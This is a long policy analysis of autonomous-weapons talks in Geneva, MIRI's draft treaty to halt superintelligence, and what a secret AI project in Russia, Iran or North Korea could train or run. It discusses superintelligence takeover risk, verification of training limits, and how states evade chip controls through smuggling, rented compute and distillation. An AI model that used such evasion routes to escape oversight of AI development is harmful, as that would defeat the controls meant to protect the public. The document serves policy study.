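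The new mandate is still a little stronger than the old one. The expert group's previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). In 2027 and 2028 it must produce the instrument itself and recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. But the group must agree on the text by consensus, and the parties must then decide by consensus what to do with it, so Russia or the United States can block a treaty at either stage.

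### The opponents and their reasons

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. It also says the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and must do so by consensus. But in a 2025 United Nations debate it welcomed the expert group's work and called for the convention to be strengthened.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. On the first day it proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). American officials have also argued for years that autonomy can protect civilians. A 2018 US working paper gave the example of munitions that identify their targets more accurately or disarm themselves if they miss. On 20 November, hours before the last concessions in Geneva, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in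 military decisions. American policy is consistent if Washington accepts such involvement as a political promise but rejects it as a legal requirement.

Israel was also reluctant to accept binding rules, according to NPR. In earlier sessions, it argued that existing law is sufficient and that more precise weapons can reduce civilian harm. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted binding rules too. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

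The diplomats did not name China among the resisting states, but the ban it supports is narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. One was that the weapon could learn to exceed its operators' expectations. Another was that nobody could stop it once it had started, so a weapon with an off switch would probably be acceptable.

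They also did not name Ukraine, which is a party to the CCW and could have objected. Ukraine uses drones whose software can complete an attack after Russian jamming has cut the link to the pilot, so a strict ban would weaken its forces. Ukraine has accepted voluntary principles on military AI.

Iran, which is often grouped with Russia, had no veto in Geneva. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* records that Iran is a party to neither the CCW nor the Mine Ban Treaty. Because it was outside the CCW, it could neither block the mandate nor be bound by a protocol. Iran abstained in the UN General Assembly's first vote on autonomous weapons, in 2023, while Russia voted against.

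Opponents of new law are right that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The dispute is about whether these duties are specific enough. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a road for six hours and destroy any tank it finds. The commander can estimate the danger to civilians at launch but cannot know whether an ambulance will be next to a tank four hours later. An opponent of new law would say the commander must not launch if the danger is too great. A supporter would want a fixed limit on the duration, area or type of target, because otherwise each army decides for itself what "too great" means. A fixed limit would also make a breach easier to prove, although inspectors would still struggle to check the software.

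Russia's obstruction was the most visible, but the Geneva talks would probably not have produced a treaty mandate even without it. The United States had asked for optional guidelines and could have withheld its own consent. Because Russia refused openly, the quieter opponents did not have to block consensus themselves.

### The summit in A Coruña and the General Assembly votes

Voluntary rules, which the United States favours, have also lost support among the main military powers. Eighty-five countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but only 35 signed its non-binding declaration of 20 principles. These include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Ukraine, Britain and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. Both had endorsed the call to action at the first summit,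 in The Hague in 2023, and the United States had also endorsed the text of the second, in Seoul in 2024.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. A voluntary text does little to solve this, because it gives governments no reason to expect restraint from one another. But Washington and Beijing refused to sign a promise that had no legal force, which suggests that they also objected to the political damage they would suffer for breaking it.

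The General Assembly can act without consensus, and large majorities there have supported rules. In December 2024 it voted 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, to adopt a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. Its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions, including China, Israel and Iran. Stop Killer Robots reported that 156 states voted for a similar resolution in 2025. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia and Israel.

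These resolutions are not binding. Few states object or abstain, but those few include most of the leading developers of military AI.

### Routes around a veto

Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. It blamed the consensus rule, the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to the participation of outside groups. It recommended negotiating a treaty in another forum.

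The convention itself may offer one route. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that under Article 8 any party can propose a protocol, and that the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough. But Article 8 also says that the conference may agree on protocols "with the full participation of all States represented", which Russia could interpret as another consensus requirement. Some of the 70 might also be unwilling to force a conference on the major powers.

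States can also take a blocked text to the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Supporters put the same text to a vote in the Assembly days later, and it passed by 154 to 3. The three objectors could no longer block the treaty, but it did not bind them.

The remaining route is to leave the UN's forums, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict these mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. States that wanted the ban negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let them adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The United States sought exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In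 December, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries in November 2026 to prepare a parallel process of this kind for AI weapons. The choice of forum may affect who joins. Commenting on the ban on cluster munitions, which states also negotiated separately, Iran said that it was unwilling to "legitimize" treaties negotiated outside the UN, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. An Article 8 conference or a General Assembly vote would at least remove that objection. But Iran also complained that such treaties disregarded states' main security interests, and it had blocked the Arms Trade Treaty inside the UN.

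### What the Mine Ban Treaty achieved without the main military powers

The Mine Ban Treaty has had a large effect even though the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea all stayed outside it. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing mines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although the end of several wars and more money for clearance also contributed.

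The treaty also influenced some states that never joined. The United States barely used anti-personnel mines for decades, and at times its policy restricted them to the Korean peninsula. But a policy is easier to reverse than a treaty obligation, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban.

Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine after 2022. The Mine Ban Treaty gave its parties no way to stop this, and some of them began to see their own restraint as a weakness. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal, citing the threat from Russia and Belarus. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine had announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension and does not let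 a state at war withdraw until the war ends.

All five states that left border Russia. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so having a dangerous neighbour was not enough to make a state leave. About 160 states remain parties, and most of them have little reason to expect an invasion. Annual casualties had risen above 6,000 by 2024, with the most in Myanmar, which never joined.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly discourage most states from buying them, stop exports from its parties and make banks wary of the manufacturers. It might also make the weapons harder for non-state groups to get. But Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which supports binding rules, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even build. Unlike mines, they depend on software and parts with many civilian uses. The United States, China, Israel and Turkey could also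 keep exporting the weapons.

The states nearest to Russia would probably be the hardest to recruit. They left the mine ban because mines slow an invading army, and autonomous drones may matter much more to their defence. If they did join, the treaty would need to let them leave or respond when an outside state used the weapons against them. Every party's promise would then depend partly on what Russia did.

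## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and its rules for outside states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, perhaps for decades, while people went on using existing AI. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Two governments could each block a rule under the treaty, whereas in Geneva any one of more than a hundred could. The draft also has detailed rules for states that refuse to join.

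The authors offer the text as an example and call its numbers guesses. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a model, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The presumption would also cover a company in an outside state that exceeded the limits only to build a better chatbot.

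### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training and propose new thresholds. In an emergency, its head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto any of the body's decisions.

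An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of fifteen. Five seats went to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, and most decisions needed only a majority. The later version's council has only two governments, which lead in AI and can react faster than fifteen could. But the other parties lose their vote, and the council can amend the agreement without their consent.

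The consensus requirement also makes it hard for the United States and China to enforce the treaty against each other. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, and if the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Nothing in the text stops either country from vetoing an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it broke the rules. To compensate, the draft has both governments run their own verification through their intelligence services, and it requires the technical body to share everything it learns with them. If one of them blocked an inspection, the other would have good reason to be suspicious, but it could respond only by applying pressure or leaving the treaty.

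### Limits on training, chips and research

| Training compute | Rule for parties |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

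The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute developers were already using in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the ceiling leaves a margin because algorithms could improve before any agreement took effect, and because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The separate limit on further training deals with open-weight models. Governments cannot recall those, but they can try to stop anyone from changing them much. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

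The limits on hardware make the training limits enforceable. Parties would have to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. At the lowest precision commonly used for training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A well-run cluster achieves roughly half of that, so sixteen chips would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. An undeclared cluster just under the limit would therefore take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

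Owners would keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors could watch with cameras and measure power use. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would obstruct training but still allow finished models to run, because training needs far more traffic between chips. Article V gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, but according to the paper's appendix, this would take up to two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, so many parties would start out in breach.

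The treaty would supervise or ban research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, chip manufacturing and chip design. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, which makes such monitoring conceivable. But they think millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them might develop a new method with ordinary computers.

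### How better algorithms erode the limits

The training compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, ten times the ceiling. The following table shows how long the limits would keep it out of reach at that rate and at two faster, hypothetical rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
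|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 2 years |

Once 10²² FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model, sixteen chips can do it in a week without anyone having to report it. The authors give this as their main reason for restricting research as well as hardware. They add that progress comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which would be a problem for the draft if much of the change came from better methods.

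The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, but each cut would bring more ordinary computers under inspection. The authors doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. A reader commenting on MIRI's post about the thresholds suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. If so, no limit on hardware would help. The parties also can't ban research in a state that has not joined.

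The draft's rules on using existing models are also out of date. It restricts training but lets people run existing models, because in August 2025 the authors did not think those models could obviously do much to advance research towards superintelligence. They warned that once models could, governments would need more invasive controls on how people use them. The automated AI development that company employees asked Washington to help pace in July 2026 is this kind of use. An updated draft would need rules on the work people may give to existing models, and such rules would be very hard to apply to open-weight models on small clusters.

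### The harm an outside state could do

In a later post on states that stay outside, MIRI lists many ways in which they could damage the agreement even if none of them built superintelligence:

- They could host research that parties have banned at home. A party could secretly move its own forbidden work there, which would weaken trust among all of them.
- They could draw away researchers. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so even a small number of departures would matter.
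- They could develop better chips and algorithms, and so reduce the size of cluster that a dangerous project needs.
- Their companies could undercut competitors that bear the costs of compliance. Those competitors would then lobby their governments not to join.
- Parties would have to pay for watching them. Small countries might stay out to avoid a share of the bill, particularly early on, when there would be few parties to split it.

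The post also describes a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. Parties would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted they could, they might abandon the agreement and race. Rivals face the same temptation in the first section's game, where each breaks a bargain it likes because it fears a third state.

### Chips, people and trade

The draft's main measure against outside states is to deny them hardware. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state that has not joined. The article also requires authorisation to export other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, which are used in many cars, phones and household devices. There is no presumption of refusal for these chips, but the power to withhold them would give the parties leverage even over states with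 no interest in AI.

States that join could own AI chips under supervision, and MIRI proposes giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The draft partly undercuts these incentives to join. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that Article VI would not stop outside states from renting monitored chips over the internet, though it says parties could close this route if necessary. Parties would have a reason to leave it open, because a government that can rent supervised chips has less need to build its own supply, but that government would also have less need to join.

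Article VIII forbids parties to help anyone with banned research by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying tools. MIRI says these duties should still bind people and companies abroad, so that a researcher who moved to an outside state to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. Each party would have to pass laws covering its citizens' conduct overseas. Such a law might deter an American who hoped to come home, but it would not affect a Russian researcher working in Russia. MIRI therefore proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, much as the United States and other countries did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

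MIRI's post also proposes banning imports of AI services developed in outside states, though the draft's articles don't include this measure. The ban would protect companies that follow the rules from cheaper competitors. It could also make staying outside expensive for a country that hoped to export AI, much as the ozone treaty's trade rules did. It would have little effect on a military project with no customers abroad, and customs officers couldn't stop people from downloading open-weight models.

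### The ladder of protective actions

Article XII covers what happens if these measures fail and there is credible evidence that a state, whether or not it has joined, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, parties would begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could take what the draft calls protective actions:

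1. sabotage by cyberattack;
2. seizure of chips;
3. military strikes to disable or destroy hardware.

The article does not require parties to take these three measures in order. MIRI's post counts sanctions as the first protective action, while the article treats them as a step before protective action. A state taking protective action would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents these rules as a way to prevent war, because states that understood the danger might attack even without the rules, and with less restraint.

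The safeguards are weaker than they look. One party could act alone, and the council would review the action only afterwards. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding that its own strike had been unnecessary. Parties also promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, but an attacked state outside the treaty has made no such promise and could retaliate as it would against any other attack.

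### Leaving the agreement

A party could leave the draft agreement if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, a phrase that many arms control treaties use. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

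Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A small country might comply to avoid a strike, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China destroy its own data centres. They mention stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. They also suggest placing important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. All of these measures would have to be in place before any country wanted to leave.

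Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a party could leave an agreement in time if an outside state caught up. He surveyed nine earlier agreements, from the naval limits of 1922 to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. None set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulated early withdrawal, with notice periods ranging from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty.

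One of his cases shows how a threat from outside can end a bargain between rivals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. The United States left it in 2002, which President George W. Bush justified by saying that Americans needed protection from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Russia had not caused that threat, and better inspections in Russia would not have removed it.

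Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement. He imagines an outside state, previously far behind, that has just obtained enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest builder of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take twelve. If the other states learn of the project immediately and give four months' notice, they can resume training by the time the data centre is ready. The period is also fairly ordinary, since 28% of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements were as short or shorter.

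There is little time for notice, though. If a data centre takes B months to build and a party discovers it after D months, the notice period can be at most B − D months. For a four-month build discovered after one month, that is three months. Finke also assumes a limit so high that reaching it takes roughly one large American data centre. Under the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s could finish a run at the ceiling in 12 days, and an outside state might have them in an existing building.

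A party that left under Finke's rules could keep its chips and defend its lead, which reassures governments before they sign but makes a rush to leave more likely. Under the MIRI draft, a party that feared an outside state could not lawfully leave with its chips and race, so it would have to trust the coalition to stop that state. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He also recommends a five-year term, because it is hard to specify now how well prepared the world must be before governments can safely relax the limits. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

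### Could the United States and China bring in or suppress everyone else?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, the next most advanced developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They claim that a coalition led by both countries, and very worried about superintelligence, could attract nearly every other state and hold back the AI projects of those that refused. The condition that the coalition is very worried makes their claim more plausible, because if the United States and China were that alarmed, other governments would probably be alarmed too.

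The supply of chips is good evidence for the claim. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the special memory that AI chips need. A country outside this network could not reproduce it quickly, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete within several years.

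But this also means the United States and China would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan from the start, and none of the three has a seat on the initial council. Taiwan is the most awkward case because Beijing does not accept it as a state. The paper suggests following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

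China's participation would make the largest difference. States under Western sanctions can now turn to Chinese suppliers, but under this agreement China would also refuse to supply them. This would work only if Beijing enforced the rules against its own companies and partners. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on another AI treaty proposal, argues from cases in Chinese technology regulation, finance and energy policy that enforcement in China can fail for domestic political reasons, and questions whether a Chinese AI regulator could be independent of politics at all.

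Smuggling is evidence against the claim. The MIRI authors themselves think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably reached China despite American export controls. If an outside state obtained 1% of the lower figure, it would have 1,000 chips, enough to reach the draft's ceiling in 12 days. The authors chose that ceiling because a model of that size would probably not be dangerous with 2025 methods. But an outside state could keep training past the ceiling, and it would not be bound by the ban on better methods.

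The nuclear record is worse for the claim than MIRI allows. The post cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and the commentary on the draft acknowledges that these did not stop it. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also have nuclear weapons. Four failures alongside some 190 parties to the treaty may count as a success for nuclear weapons, but MIRI says that even one failure would be too many for superintelligence.

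The length of the halt raises the standard further. In the first section's game, joint restraint could not last once the chance of being overtaken passed one in four. To stay below that over a twenty-year halt, the coalition would have to keep the chance below about 1.4% a year, compared with about 5.6% for a five-year term like Finke's. The game's payoffs are invented, so the exact numbers don't matter much, but a coalition good enough for five years may be far from good enough for twenty.

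The claim is most convincing for countries that depend on imported chips and on trade with both powers, which is most of the world. It is also plausible for a poor state with few chips, at least until algorithms improve. For a nuclear-armed state with its own scientists and a stock of chips, it is mostly an assertion. The authors concede that members of the UN Security Council will join only if it serves their interests. The Russian government would know that a threat to bomb one of its data centres carried risks that the strikes on Iran in June 2025 did not.

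### Objections and replies

MIRI agrees that the political will does not exist, but argues that policies often look impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. It proposes to reach a treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. Negotiated limits would come only after that. The incident channel of September 2026 fits the second stage, but the two governments have announced no exchange of data on models or chips. A crisis could also make an agreement less likely. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused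 and built its own bomb.

The agreement would also give governments power that they could misuse. They would know where the chips are and what researchers are doing, and an authoritarian state could use that knowledge for other purposes. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, could become impossible to remove. That argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon, since they would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit. The draft also concentrates power internationally. Abecassis, one of its authors, describes it as a defensive military alliance of former rivals, but a government with no vote on the council might see two rivals dividing control of a technology between them.

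The restrictions would also slow useful research, possibly including the safety research that would let governments lift them. More capable models are useful to experiment on and can help with the research. The drafters regret the restrictions and want to keep them narrow, but they do not trust a plan that relies on early advanced AI to work out how to control its successors, because the early systems might be unsafe or not capable enough. A supervised project with larger models could be a compromise. The draft's exemption for safety work could allow one, but either the United States or China could veto it.

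Finally, many people doubt that the risk justifies these measures. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that takes the danger seriously, treats this doubt separately from other objections, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to discuss how to reduce it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable by the standards of the nuclear industry. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such estimates rest on judgement rather than a record of past cases.

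The paper adds that governments could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI by terrorists. Their support would widen the coalition but weaken its enforcement. A president who signed to protect jobs might well agree to inspections and export controls, but would have little reason to risk a war over a data centre in a country that had never joined.

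## A secret AI project in an outside state: what it could build and who would notice

Other governments have to know about a forbidden AI project in an outside state before they can act against it. Suppose the Russian government puts 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a disused factory, admits no inspectors and starts to train a large AI model. That size is realistic, because Russia's three best-known AI supercomputers together have roughly that much computing capacity.

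### The hardware and models of Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia makes no advanced chips. It built the supercomputers it uses to train AI models before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the sanctions that followed, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). The most powerful machine it has disclosed is Chervonenkis, owned by the internet company Yandex. The Moscow Times (2025) gave its speed as 29.42 quadrillion operations a second, which ranked it 79th in the world in June 2025, down from 19th before the invasion.

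That ranking measures high-precision arithmetic, which AI training does not need, but a rough conversion is possible. Chervonenkis uses Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that performs about 19.5 trillion high-precision operations a second, so it must have about 1,500 of them. In AI training, an A100 does about a third of the work of an H100, so Chervonenkis is equivalent to a little under 500 H100s. Yandex's other two supercomputers are smaller, so all three together are equivalent to fewer than 1,500 H100s.

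In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck the data centres that house three Yandex supercomputers and put all three machines out of service, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The sites that drones hit that month, some of which belonged to the state-owned bank Sber, held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex has since moved the three machines to new sites, according to Radio Svoboda's *Три суперкомпьютера "Яндекса" перенесены на новые площадки*, so at least some of the hardware survived.

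Russia may also have many unannounced chips. Its companies buy servers through parallel imports, without the manufacturer's permission. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that deliveries of servers with graphics chips have fallen sharply from the thousands. A thousand servers with eight chips each would contain 8,000 chips, although many such servers have fewer or weaker ones.

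Estimates of Russia's lag in AI vary. *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* (Stan, 2026) puts Russia nine months behind China and the United States. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes models such as Sber's GigaChat as niche products for the domestic market, above all for the state. Kiselev blames the lag on the emigration of specialists and weak property rights as well as sanctions. A gap of only nine months would be surprising with hardware this old unless Russian developers borrowed from abroad, as some do. T-Bank, for example, has built models on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

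Reliable counts of the AI chips in Iran and North Korea are hard to find. The National (2025) reported that sanctions block sales of Nvidia's chips to Iranian companies. In August 2025, Iranian vice-president Hossein Afshin promised that a "GPU farm", a shared pool of graphics chips, would open that October. The announcement in ANA's *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October* (2025) did not give its size. Iran had unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. According to Iran International, officials described the platform's open-source basis as protection against sanctions.

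A South Korean research institute found that North Korea relies on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips for its military, surveillance and hacking work, according to Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* describes an earlier report from the same institute that named Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards. Gaming cards are a poor substitute for AI chips. Even with the RTX 4090, a top model from 2022, it takes about six cards to match one H100 in raw speed, and they exchange data with each other much more slowly. But they are easy to buy, and many proposals for controlling AI hardware leave them out.

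### What an outside state can get without training a model

A government that only wants to use advanced AI can download an open-weight model and run it. Running a model takes about two operations per token for every parameter it uses, so a large model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time needs 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests 20% as an illustrative figure for the share of a chip's top speed that this work achieves. For an H100, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 2,500 tokens a second. The imaginary project's 1,000 chips could produce 2.5 million tokens a second, enough for 50,000 copies of the model that each write 50 tokens a second.

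Those copies could look for flaws in foreign computer systems or test ideas for better AI. Iranian hackers have already used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for research, programming and fake messages. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found that AI sped up their existing work but gave them no new kinds of attack. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, which can see how people use their models and have published what Iranian groups did with them. No foreign company can see how a state uses a downloaded model on its own chips.

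North Korean hackers may have made that change. The security company Genians reported in August 2026 that a group called Kimsuky was running language models on its own servers. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, cyberwarrior76 considers the evidence credible but notes that it comes from a single company and is unconfirmed.

An outside state could also rent chips. A 29-day run on 1,000 H100s takes about 700,000 chip-hours and would cost about $2 million at $3 an hour. Any government could afford that, so the obstacle is finding a provider that will accept it as a customer. DatacenterDynamics reports that Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies urged governments to work with cloud companies because North Korea could use their services to get round sanctions. North Korea has long used front companies for its weapons programmes.

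Russia has better prospects, because it has friendly neighbours. In November 2026 Kazakhstan's president told Vladimir Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in his country, a month after the Kazakh company Freedom Holding announced a large order of Nvidia's B300 chips. A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services approve, according to *Казахстан усиливает сотрудничество в сфере ИИ с Россией*, a Russian-language summary of the same news. Renting would still be risky for a secret project, because the provider would know how many chips it used and for how long, and could tell Washington.

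Distillation also needs little hardware. The project would question a stronger model and train an open-weight model on its answers. DeepSeek improved several smaller models in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples that it had made with its R1 model. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, there would be 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so for a model with 70 billion parameters the total is

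6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s could do this in about three days. The total is also about one-sixtieth of the level at which the MIRI draft treaty bans further training of an existing model. A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, especially on tasks the questions did not cover, so distillation mostly helps a state follow the leaders. A company can try to stop it by closing accounts that send too many questions, but not if the state runs an open-weight teacher on its own computers.

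### How long it would take to train a model from scratch

If a training run needs C operations and the project has n chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes

C ÷ (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

That speed is about 40% of the 989 × 10¹² operations per second an H100 can perform at the precision developers commonly use. The shorter times in the discussion of the draft treaty are based on less precise arithmetic, which is faster but makes training less stable.

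The table uses a power figure from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), which estimates that an H100 draws about 1 kilowatt with its share of the server, and 1.6 kilowatts with cooling as well.

| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years | 26 kW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | 1.6 MW |
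| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | 16 MW |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months | 160 MW |

With 1,000 chips, the project would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If the state already has the chips and a suitable building, that month is its breakout time, the time it needs to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to ignore the rules. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be infeasible with that many chips.

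If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds a year, then after three years the project could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in the same 29 days with about 37 chips, a 27th as many. After four years, 1,000 chips could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model in about a year.

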